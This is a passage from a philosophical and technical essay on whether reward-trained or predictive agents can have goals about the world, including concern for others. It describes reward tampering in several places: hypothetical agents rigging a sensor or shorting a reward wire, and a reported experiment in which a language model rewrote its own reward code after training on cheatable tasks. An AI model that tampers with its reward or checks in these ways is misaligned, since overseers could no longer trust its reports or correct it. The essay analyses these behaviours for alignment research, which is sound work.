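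For example, suppose that a door opens on 70% of attempts. The agent can press the left button, and succeed if the door then opens at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or press the right button, and succeed if it opens more than $k$ times. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the best possible agent presses the right button for every $k$ up to 6 and the left button from 7 onwards. We can estimate the 70% figure from where its choices switch, even if no part of its network looks like a model of a door.

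An agent that aims only at the next state doesn't need a model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent can reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's conditions. The average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

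The theorem covers the neighbour only if her health is part of the state, in which case the agent must know how its actions affect her. But the agent has to be good at making her ill as well as making her well, because the theorem's goals include both. So this kind of generality guarantees that the agent knows how to affect her health, but not that it cares about her. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in its model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

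Two later papers extend the result to agents that see only part of the world. One of them, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), replaces the requirement of success at every goal with good average performance on a set of prediction tests. The agent's memory must then distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different test results. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test. This limit applies to the neighbour when she never affects reward.

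Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, follows Richens and colleagues in using goals about real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Its choices must still reflect the real probabilities. If the goals concern only observations, the agent may not need to know what causes them. An agent whose camera shows the same grey image whatever happens can be perfect at every goal about images while knowing nothing else. A preference solipsist may therefore need a world model less than other agents do, although a very capable one would need it to protect its reward.

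### Where the goal is

Reinforcement learning researchers often assume the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a reward signal the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports that a reward function can capture someone's preferences about outcomes exactly when those preferences obey five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns timing. Completeness, one of the standard four, requires a definite ranking of any two outcomes, so it excludes anyone who thinks that happiness and justice cannot be compared.

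These conditions determine which goals a designer can write down as rewards, but not what an agent will pursue after training on those rewards. Unlike AIXI, Dreamer 4 receives no rewards while it plays. Its policy head chooses each action based on the images, the earlier actions and the current task.

Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes an agent with a learned model as two systems. One makes plans and has desires about things in its world model. The other is a simple process that adjusts those desires to match the rewards that arrive, without understanding what any of them are about. A standard rule for such adjustments is

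$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,[\,r+V(s')-V(s)\,],$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the current state, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose that a mouse hears a bell and then gets cheese, with a reward of 1, and that $\alpha$ is 0.5. If nothing of value follows the cheese, the value of the bell rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and approaches 1. The mouse now runs towards the bell, although the bell is not a reward. Byrnes concludes that a planning agent of this kind is generally trying to get something, but that this is usually not the reward signal.

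### Predicted reward is not utility

A reward head takes hidden states as input, as Hibbard's utility function does. But a designer gives Hibbard's function its meaning, whereas the reward head learns to predict whatever reward arrived, so it is not a goal about the world. If an agent looks after a friend, and a sensor gives a reward of 1 when she seems well, the reward head learns to predict the sensor's reward.

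| Hidden state | Reward received | Utility of the friend's health |
|---|---|---|
| She is well, and the sensor works | 1 | 1 |
| She is ill, and the sensor works | 0 | 0 |
| She is ill, and the agent has rigged the sensor | 1 | 0 |

A reward head that has learned from all three states correctly predicts a reward of 1 for the rigged sensor, and better training would make this prediction more certain. An agent that plans with these predictions will rig the sensor whenever that is easier than helping her, even if its model represents her illness in perfect detail.

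An agent that has never rigged the sensor has no such data, so its reward head's prediction there is a guess. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of gap in MuZero agents, training 30 on each of two simple control problems and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The learned models predicted total reward less accurately the more the tested behaviour differed from the behaviour that produced the training data. MuZero's search partly makes up for this by favouring familiar actions.

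This ignorance can protect the friend for a while. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.8 from helping her and, wrongly, 0.4 from rigging the sensor, so it helps. If it then rigs the sensor by accident and moves its estimate halfway towards the actual reward of 1, the estimate rises to 0.7. A second accident raises it to 0.85, and the agent then starts rigging the sensor on purpose. An agent that learns only from recordings, as Dreamer 4 does, avoids such accidents but never finds out whether its estimate was too high.

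### Reward or the things that led to it

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents don't optimise for reward. On his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these can be about anything. A robot rewarded for each cup it washes might come to want clean cups, full dishwashers or praise from its owner. It might also come to want reward, but that is one of many possible results.

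People are the favourite example because our brains use reinforcement learning, yet most of us care about more than our brain's reward signals. Parents care about their children, and many people refuse addictive drugs that they know would feel wonderful. But evolution selected our ancestors for keeping their children alive, and it could have added whatever machinery this took. Suppose people had an 80% chance of ending up with goals about the world if reinforcement learning usually produces such goals, and a 50% chance if it usually produces a desire for reward. Our having such goals then multiplies the odds that reinforcement learning usually produces them by only 1.6, which raises a 50% probability to about 62%.

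Byrnes gives two more specific reasons. The adjustment process tends to credit whatever the agent had in mind just before the reward, which is rarely the reward signal itself. The process also stops once something predicts the reward correctly. For example, a child learns early that sweets are good, so $V$ for eating sweets already matches the reward. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the taste. Her brain already predicts the reward by then, so the process doesn't attach value to the signals. Byrnes expects such agents to have at most a weak desire for reward, which competes with their other desires, but he allows that the process may favour simple sensory features over abstract ideas.

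This argument works only if the agent's knowledge about its reward doesn't affect its predictions of reward. Suppose an agent has learned to value pressing a red button, and later works out that a wire behind the wall carries the button's signal. It may still value the button. But if its reward head generalises well enough to predict that shorting the wire will also produce reward, an agent trained like Dreamer 4 would learn to short the wire by training in imagination, without first having done it by accident. A small reward head trained only on button presses might well fail to predict this, but relying on that failure seems less safe with an agent that can reason about its own training.

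Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that agents may learn goals about the outside world that correlated with reward during training, and that these can include goals about the process that assigns rewards. An agent that wants its supervisor to record a high score isn't strictly a preference solipsist, since the supervisor's records are outside it, but it could be just as dangerous to the supervisor.

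### Reward as evidence

Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that the signal that teaches an agent need not be what the agent tries to maximise. He compares reward to the light that reaches the eye. We use light to judge how far away a tree is, but our belief is about the tree's distance, not about light. In the same way, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which the mind tries to maximise.

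Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that helping its friend has high basic value. A genuine reward arrives 90% of the time if this is true and 20% of the time if it is false. After one reward, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.7\times0.9}{0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2}\approx0.91.$$

If the agent has rigged the signal, the reward arrives whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the hypothesis's probability stays at 0.7. Rigging the signal is like creating an optical illusion for oneself. A rational agent that knows the source of the illusion gains nothing from it, for the same reason that Hibbard's agent gains nothing from fake pictures.

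This shows that reinforcement learning is compatible with a refusal to tamper, but it doesn't show that the agents we train will refuse. To refuse, an agent has to interpret a reward differently when it knows that it has tampered with the signal. That requires a correct account of its sensors, which Everitt and Hutter feared designers could not specify. The simple adjustment rule for $V$ has no such account, so it raises the value of a rigged signal like any other. De Font-Reaulx also notes that learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading. If healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar, the agent will never learn to eat well.

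De Font-Reaulx's theory also leaves open whether anyone's motives are other-regarding. Basic value is whatever quantity steers the mind. In his example, a man lives for holiness, and we can explain the man's psychology whether or not holiness exists. Another mind's basic value might depend on a friend's health or only on its own comfort. De Font-Reaulx adds that nothing has final or instrumental value "full stop", because every motive aims at expected basic value. Someone who helps a friend for the friend's sake might object that this makes an abstract quantity, rather than the friend's good, the aim of helping.

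### Experiments on what trained agents pursue

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent got a reward only for reaching it. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the far end. It had learned to pursue something that had coincided with reward in training, even when that meant missing the reward.

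This fits Turner's view, but it also fits an agent that wants reward and wrongly believes the reward is at the end of the level. The agent had no separate world model that the experimenters could check for such a belief. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an agent that knows where the reward is and still goes somewhere else.

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models access to what looked like the code for their own reward. They first trained a model on a series of tasks where it could cheat, in ways that ranged from flattering the user to altering a checklist. The model then rewrote its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had never been trained to do so. A model that hadn't been trained on those tasks never tried to in 100,000 trials.

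Training can therefore produce an agent that sometimes pursues the reward signal itself. But the model rewrote the code in only 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700. An agent whose only goal was reward, and that understood what the code did, should have rewritten it almost every time. The model may have failed to notice the opportunity in most trials, or it may have had other goals that usually outweighed reward.

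The button and the wire would make a cleaner test. Experimenters could train an agent to press the button, confirm from its forecasts that it expects shorting the wire to yield as much reward with less effort, and then give it access to both. An agent that wants reward would short the wire, so if it keeps pressing the button after the experimenters have ruled out habit, it wants something outside itself, in this case something about the button.

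## Whether prediction alone can supply motives

The agents described so far have one part that makes forecasts and another that ranks them by reward, utility or loss. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think a mind needs only the forecasts. On their view, wanting a glass of water is a way of predicting that one is drinking it, and one drinks because this makes the prediction come true. If they are right, a predictor of sensory input that can act already has motives.

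### Free energy and surprise

The best-known theory of this kind is the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An agent has a model of how hidden states $s$ cause observations $o$. The surprise of an observation is $-\log p(o)$, so improbable observations have high surprise, whether or not anyone feels astonished. Calculating it exactly means summing over every possible hidden state, which is usually too hard. The agent instead keeps an approximate belief $q(s)$ and reduces its variational free energy, which is never less than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives two equivalent formulas for it:

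$$F=D[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)]-\log p(o)=D[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(o\mid s)].$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. In the first formula, free energy is the error in the agent's belief plus the surprise. The second formula uses only quantities the agent can calculate, which are how far the belief has moved from the prior and how well the belief accounts for the observation.

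Suppose you hear scratching at the door, and you had thought a cat and a loose branch equally likely to be outside. A cat would scratch with probability 0.8 and a branch with probability 0.2, so the scratching had a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 1 bit. If you keep believing the two are equally likely, your free energy is 1.32 bits. If you raise the probability of a cat to 0.8, your free energy falls to 1 bit, the lowest any belief can give.

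From then on, only a new observation can reduce it. If you predict that your hands are warm and they feel cold, you can stop predicting warmth or hold your hands near the stove. Reducing prediction errors by acting is called active inference. It belongs to predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain works by reducing prediction errors.

### The dark room

An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise could apparently stay in a dark, silent room forever. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent behaves similarly when it sets its delusion box to output only zeros. Critics of Friston's theory ask why most animals don't stay in such rooms.

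*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses the dark-room problem as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its input. Suppose a cave beetle's model gives darkness a probability of 99% in any minute, and a lark's gives it 1%. Each dark minute then has a surprise of about 0.014 bits for the beetle and 6.6 bits for the lark, so the lark leaves. In the same way, creatures that expect to eat and move about will do so. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) calls the dark-room problem a misapprehension for this reason, and gives aversion to low blood sugar as an example of an expectation that natural selection can build in.

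Thornton objects that the model, rather than the principle of minimising surprise, now explains most of the agent's behaviour. He imagines robots that film football matches and minimise surprise, but calculate probabilities in different ways. They all see the same blob of pink pixels. One robot expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture, so it wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag to look at. Another expects the sorts of events that people expect at a football match, so it recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Both robots minimise surprise, but only the second responds to an object rather than seeking a pattern in its own camera image.

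### Predictions that resist the evidence

Friston's reply works only if the lark still gives darkness a probability of 1% after an hour in the dark. A universal predictor would raise that probability, because it learns from its input. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, that it eats on 99% of days and that it will never eat again, and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the first. Each day without food divides these odds by 100, so after two days they are 10 to 1 in favour of never eating again. An agent that acted only to make its predictions come true would then have little reason to look for food.

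Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, makes a similar objection. If he lay in the dark with his eyes shut, Klein says, he could correctly predict that he would get hungrier and then die, but predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it. He argues that the solutions that rely on prediction alone either don't fit the evidence or need too much computation. He thinks the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

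So some predictions have to resist evidence if they are to make the agent act. Klein later pointed out that this makes it hard for an agent to learn new values. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) sets out the argument. Suppose a woman predicts that she drinks from the well when she is thirsty. She should abandon this prediction if she learns that the well is contaminated, but not just because she has gone thirsty for a day. Ordinary Bayesian updating would revise the prediction in both cases. Writing in exceptions for contaminated water, religious fasts, hunger strikes and so on would soon make the prediction impossibly long. If desires are separate from predictions, we can simply say that she now prefers bottled water.

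In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) worry that self-predictions could explain any behaviour. For example, one could say that people give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied to Skinner that such explanations are empty if they fit every possible behaviour.

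In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that agents make optimistic predictions and hold them with different degrees of confidence, or "precision". The body keeps expecting enough glucose throughout a famine. Other predictions gain precision from habit or from parents and peers, and can lose it. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths may revise this expectation after poor results, and the goal then becomes an ordinary belief. They add that the usual explanation of charity, that people give because they want to be charitable, is circular too.

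The objection that explaining actions by desires is circular has some merit. But saying that someone wants to help the poor isn't empty if it also lets us predict that she will give anonymously, or switch to a charity that helps more people. A defender of self-predictions can make the same forecasts by specifying exactly what the donor predicts, so the objection gives little reason to prefer either theory.

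Sun and Firestone's reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), contains better objections. They imagine that the dark room has a thermostat, a nutrient drip, and whatever else the body needs. The room now meets every bodily expectation, yet few people would stay. Van de Cruys and colleagues could say that people also expect hikes and friends. But Sun and Firestone argue that we can tell which predictions are optimistic only if we already know what someone desires. An ascetic, for example, might be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation.

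Another of their objections is that people sometimes act against their pessimistic predictions. Before a night out, a man predicts that he will drink too much, so he takes less cash and asks his friends to watch him. If people act to fulfil their predictions, his prediction should make him drink more, and his friends, who now share it, should encourage him.

The objection matters even more for other-regarding motives, because people often try to prevent what they expect to happen to someone they care about. A doctor may be nearly certain that a patient will die and still do everything she can to save him. She needs one state to represent what will probably happen and another to represent what she is trying to bring about. A defender could call the second state an optimistic prediction held with great precision, but the doctor would bet against it if asked, so it functions as a desire.

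Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) answer the dark room problem differently in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that an agent that minimises its errors over the long term will leave the room to explore, because what it learns improves its later predictions. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long term is, and mention a terminally ill patient who takes the trip she has always wanted, though she won't live to make much use of what she learns. In any case, curiosity would not make the agent care about anyone, as Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker shows.

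### Expected free energy

More recent models of active inference give the agent separate preferences. The agent scores each plan $\pi$ by its expected free energy, and a lower score is better. If the preferences concern observations, the score is

$$G(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}[\log P^*(o)]-I(o;s).$$

The distribution $P^*$ gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers, so the first term is low when the plan is likely to produce them. $I(o;s)$ is the mutual information between observations and hidden states, or how much the agent expects to learn about the world from its observations.

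$G$ also equals the sum of risk and ambiguity. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) defines risk as the divergence between the outcomes the agent expects and those it prefers, and ambiguity as the uncertainty that would remain about an outcome if its causes were known.

According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), expected free energy without preferences reduces to information gain. An agent guided by this score would explore, much like the information-seeking agent that ignored the noisy square in AIXIjs. The preferences must come from somewhere else. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that someone usually has to specify them in advance, because active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do.

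An agent of this kind can believe that it is thirsty while preferring not to be. Junker and colleagues therefore conclude that it has states that function as desires, even though the theory describes them as probabilities. In their view, predictive processing cannot both posit only one kind of mental state and explain everything that minds do.

### Preferring a picture or a person

The preferences can also concern hidden states. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives a formula for each case and notes that the software it describes used preferences over outcomes, which are what the agent observes. Someone applying the theory therefore still has to choose between solipsistic and outward goals.

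The agent from the earlier example can either help its friend or play a recording of her on its screen. As before, she will be well with probability 0.8 if it helps and 0.3 if it plays the recording. The agent assigns a preferred probability of 99% either to her looking well on the screen or to her being well. Together, her health and whether the recording is playing determine the picture, so there is no ambiguity and the score is just the risk, in bits.

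| Action | Score if the preference is about the screen | Score if the preference is about her health |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Play the recording | 0.01 | 3.77 |

The two agents make the same forecasts, but the one with a preference about the screen plays the recording, while the one with a preference about the friend's health helps her.

A weaker preference about the screen can lead the agent to help its friend. If the preferred probability of a healthy picture is 90% instead of 99%, helping scores 0.06 and the recording scores 0.15, so the agent chooses the lower score and helps. It does this because the working screen gives it information that the recording would hide, and this now matters more than the chance of an unwelcome picture. The agent isn't acting for the friend's sake, but a tester who saw only its choice could conclude that it was.

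Designers can also leave some variables out of the preferences. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats the agent as preferring whatever it predicts for those variables, so they add nothing to the risk. If the designers leave out the friend's health, the agent may accurately predict her death and have no preference against it.

### Is survival the only final motive?

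Friston says in the 2012 conversation that the free energy principle is meant to explain only how biological systems conserve themselves in a changing environment. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* (2019) says that the way an organism maintains its boundary is "thoroughly self-directed". This might suggest that all of an organism's preferences ultimately serve its own survival.

But the reason a creature has a preference can differ from what the preference is about. Suppose birds feed their chicks because earlier birds that did so left more descendants. A bird today may still want only for its chicks to be fed. In an active inference model, the bird's $P^*$ could give high probability to hidden states in which the chicks are fed, without including a term for the bird's own survival. The bird would then protect itself only to the extent that doing so helped the chicks.

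Van de Cruys and colleagues say that in a hunger striker or a martyr, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than signals from the body. If survival were everyone's only final motive, the martyr would be making a mistake by her own standards. If some people have other final motives, survival alone does not determine what an organism prefers.

Clark also raises this problem in the 2012 conversation. Many kinds of animal live in the same woodland, each with a different way of life, so he doubts that the free energy principle can determine which is optimal. Friston answers that one could rank them by their average surprise. That may be possible, but a martyr or the designer of an artificial agent could not work out what to value from a ranking of models by how well they keep the agents that use them in familiar states.

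Friston also points out that a social creature's model of the world includes models of others, which include models of it, up to a limit set by its brain size. This gives the creature the beliefs it needs to care about others, but a con man needs the same beliefs. It also matters whether the creature's preference is about the other's pain or about its own discomfort at seeing that pain. An agent that prefers not to feel discomfort can either help someone who is suffering or look away, and if looking away is easier and works just as well, its preference gives it no reason to help.

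### A universal agent that seeks influence

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) claims that a self-predicting version of AIXI acquires a motive of its own as it learns. Empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens next. An agent in a hall with four doors to different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment over its next step, because it can bring about any of four outcomes. It has none in a locked cell where every action has the same result.

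They start from Self-AIXI, an agent from 2023 that predicts its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. It keeps a weighted mixture $\zeta$ of policies and gives more weight to those that predicted its past actions well. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for the difference between $\zeta$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the original Self-AIXI. They then express an approximate measure of empowerment as

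$$\mathcal{E}=I-\sum_i D(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i),$$

where $I$ is the true empowerment and the sum is over the next few actions. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the sum falls to zero, so $\mathcal{E}$ rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment, and that it may seek power even when this brings no extra reward.

The conclusion doesn't follow from this equation, because learning closes the gap between $\mathcal{E}$ and $I$ without increasing $I$. Suppose the cell gives a reward of 1 in every cycle and the hall gives none. The optimal policy is to enter the cell and stay there. Once Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour perfectly, the gap is zero, but the agent can't influence anything from the cell, so its empowerment and its estimate of that empowerment are both 0.

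Hayashi and Takahashi explicitly assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that the agent has unlimited computation and memory, and that it can approximate empowerment. Their added penalty also refers to $\pi^*$, which the agent doesn't know while it is still learning. They report no experiments.

They also equate AIXI's planning with minimising expected free energy, and infer that AIXI is inherently curious. They equate the two by converting the expected reward of each action into a probability of taking it, so the preferences in the resulting theory still come from reward.

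A designer could add empowerment to an agent's goals, but that motive would be self-regarding. If the agent measured its influence by its own future percepts, it would leave the trapped miner where he is, because rescuing him would never affect those percepts. An agent that wanted to save miners would often seek influence too, but as a means of reaching them.

### Negarestani's case against the inductive mind

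The philosopher Reza Negarestani rejects the idea that general intelligence is nothing but inductive prediction, and criticises Solomonoff's and Hutter's theories for relying on it. He begins with David Hume's problem of induction, which is that nothing we have observed can prove what will happen next. Predicting the future means going beyond our observations, which deductive arguments can't do and inductive arguments can do only without a guarantee.

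Negarestani thinks memory has the same problem. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with people who remember a past that never happened. A purely inductive agent therefore can't take even its data for granted. Negarestani argues that preferring simple hypotheses doesn't help either, because the proof that such a predictor is reliable already assumes that the data come from a computable source.

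He also uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. From this he infers that a purely inductive agent could never establish which model of itself and the world is correct. He thinks a mind also needs deduction, concepts whose use depends on context, and the ability to propose explanations. In his view, intelligence involves choosing where to apply compression.

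Most of these arguments concern knowledge and do little to show that an inductive agent could not have other-regarding motives. Hume's and Russell's doubts apply to people as well, and a father who can't prove that last week happened still wants his daughter to be well. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove but doesn't restrict which goals it can pursue. AIXI isn't purely inductive, since it also has a rule for choosing actions.

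Negarestani's remark about where to apply compression is more relevant. A predictor that tries to compress its whole input treats every bit alike. If predicting a flickering lamp and predicting a cry of pain each save one bit, the two predictions count equally, so this measure doesn't make the person in pain more important than the lamp.

### What has to be added to the forecasts

A designer can turn any utility function $u$ on a finite set of states into preferences for an active inference agent by setting

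$$P^*(s)=\frac{2^{u(s)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The preference term $-\mathbb{E}[\log P^*(s)]$ is then the expected utility with its sign reversed, plus a constant. A preferred probability of 99% for the friend being well, for example, is the same as valuing her health about 6.6 units above her illness. The rest of $G$ doesn't depend on $P^*$. The theory therefore permits any goal that a utility function on those states can express, whether solipsistic or not, but it doesn't supply one.

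A theory with only optimistic predictions requires a similar choice about which predictions the agent keeps despite contrary evidence. An agent that keeps predicting that it will eat looks for food for itself, while one that keeps predicting that its friend will eat looks for food for the friend. These two agents can start with the same model and receive the same data. A universal predictor protects neither prediction from the evidence, so after enough days without food it will predict that the agent and its friend will both starve.

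## Concern for others for their own sake

An agent that finds food for its friend may still be doing it for itself. Step 4 of the argument is that a goal that concerns only one's own percepts is solipsistic. The baby monitor example showed that this is ambiguous, because an agent can calculate its utility from its percepts and still want the baby to be warm. There is a similar flaw in the much older argument that people do everything for themselves, since every desire they act on is their own and they are pleased when they get what they want.

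### Whose desire it is and what it is for

Psychological egoism is the theory that all our final goals are self-regarding. Its best-known form is psychological hedonism, the theory that our only final goals are to get pleasure and avoid pain. Suppose Maria sends money to the victims of a flood and feels good about it. A psychological hedonist thinks her final goal was to feel good.

Maria's having the desire doesn't support this, because who has a desire doesn't determine what would satisfy it. Her belief that the water is rising is also hers, but it is about the water. If acting "for myself" means only acting on a desire of mine, then egoism rules nothing out and is true even of a man who knowingly dies to save a stranger.

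Maria's pleasure needs a separate answer, and Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, gave one in sermons he published in 1726. He argued that we get this kind of pleasure only from things we already want. If Maria hadn't cared what happened to the families, the news that they had new homes wouldn't have pleased her. Her pleasure presupposes a desire for their good, so it can't fully explain that desire.

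The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out a gap in this reply. Maria may need to want the families' good to enjoy the news, but she could want it only as a means to pleasure. A man who wants money only for what it buys is still pleased to find a banknote. So Butler shows that people want things other than pleasure, but not that they want them for their own sake. One could test whether Maria does by offering her the same pleasure for less money and seeing whether she still sends the money.

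### What natural selection would build

In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson looked for an answer in evolution. Parents who look after their children leave more descendants, so natural selection favours motives that reliably make them do it. A purely hedonistic parent helps only if they notice that the child needs help, feel bad about it, and believe that helping will end the bad feeling. A parent whose final goal is the child's well-being doesn't depend on the bad feeling.

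Sober and Wilson argued that a parent with both hedonistic and altruistic motives would help its child more reliably than a pure hedonist. If each motive fails to produce help on 5% of occasions, and the failures are independent, both fail together on only 0.25%. They also thought the altruistic motive would have been easy to evolve, because even a hedonistic parent needs beliefs about how the child is doing.

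The two motives may not fail independently, since a parent who doesn't notice the child's need won't act on either. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that evolution could also have made hedonists reliable by building in the belief that helping one's child brings relief, and protecting that belief from contrary evidence. Adding another final goal would then have little advantage. Sober and Wilson's argument makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that parents have other-regarding motives.

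### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine offers an easier way to get pleasure. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine gives you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, and you forget that you chose to enter it. Anyone who wants only pleasant experiences should accept. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of the 79 students given Nozick's scenario (84%) preferred reality.

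In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave it. He gave each version of the story to 24 students. Weijers reports that only three chose reality when it meant life in a maximum-security prison. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that only half did when it meant life as a millionaire in Monaco.

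De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this bias with students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that risk aversion may also affect people's answers.

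Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. About 55% of participants thought the stranger should choose the machine. Rowland then made the two lives equally enjoyable, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. He concludes that many people value both reality and pleasure, and will give up reality if the gain in pleasure is large enough.

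Rowland's participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious flaw. But participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A larger problem is that participants gave up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who thought reality mattered only slightly would have chosen it.

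These experiments weaken the case that most people value reality for itself, but they don't support psychological hedonism. Someone who turns down a more pleasant life because she prefers the one she knows isn't maximising her pleasure, unless her only reason for refusing is to avoid the distress of leaving.

The experiments are less informative about concern for others, because participants were asked what would be best for the person in the machine. Nozick also specified that everyone else could use a machine, so nobody would need to stay behind to help. Some participants still refused because they had responsibilities to others or couldn't ignore a husband and son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as possible failures to accept the terms of the story, but they are the most relevant answers for a test of egoism.

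*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) comes closer to testing this. Of 140 people, 42% thought they should enter an experience machine. Of another 101 people, who read that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. Both versions promised the experience of being with improved copies of loved ones. So some people seem to have rejected the machine because they wanted to be with their actual friends and family, not just to experience their company, although they may have wanted this for their own benefit rather than their loved ones'.

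A more direct test would separate a loved one's welfare from one's own experience. Suppose a father chooses whether his sick daughter recovers while he believes she died, or dies while he believes she recovered. Either way, he will forget choosing. If he chooses her recovery, he accepts years of grief for a result he will never know about. A hedonist might reply that he is avoiding a moment of guilt, so we offer him a pill that prevents the guilt. A father who wanted only to feel good would take the pill and let her die.

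The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues ran a milder real test in 1981. Students watched a woman apparently receiving electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some could leave after two of the ten rounds, while others had to keep watching. Among those who could leave, 91% of students who had learned that she was very like them offered to take her place, compared with 18% of those who had learned that she was unlike them. If the students who were like her had wanted only to end their own distress at watching, most should have left. But they might have offered in order to avoid feeling guilty afterwards, so the result is good evidence against only one kind of egoism.

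### Valuing another's inferred welfare

A designer can give the agent another's welfare as a final goal, as Sober and Wilson think evolution did. With Hibbard's formula, the agent's utility is the average of $W(z)$ over the hidden states $z$ that its friend may be in, where $W(z)$ measures how well she is doing in $z$. As with the recording on the screen, faking the signs of her welfare would gain the agent nothing. The agent refuses the delusion box, and it frees the trapped miner if $W$ also covers him. It leaves the warning if $W$ covers what happens after its own end, and it stands by the teacher when her welfare no longer affects its reward.

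The designer has to decide whose welfare $W$ measures and what welfare is. If $W$ covers only humans, the agent may let a dog starve, and if $W$ defines "human" too loosely, the agent may care for a wax figure. If $W$ measures only freedom from pain, the best way to help the friend may be to keep her unconscious. The agent would still have her welfare as a final goal, but with a poor definition of welfare.

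### Rewarding the signs of another's state

Another approach gives the agent needs of its own and makes a partner's needs affect its reward. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) based their experiment on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner, who can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step, then stays low until the agent eats. The trial ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

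The possessor has a "drive", which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Its reward is proportional to the fall in its drive. In the coupled version, half the partner's drive is added to its own:

$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. Eating keeps the possessor's energy high, while passing the food carries a 10% risk that this energy drops, which raises the possessor's drive by 0.29 on average. Passing is therefore a loss without the coupling. The coupling means that passing also reduces the total drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, so the net reduction is about 1.18 on that step.

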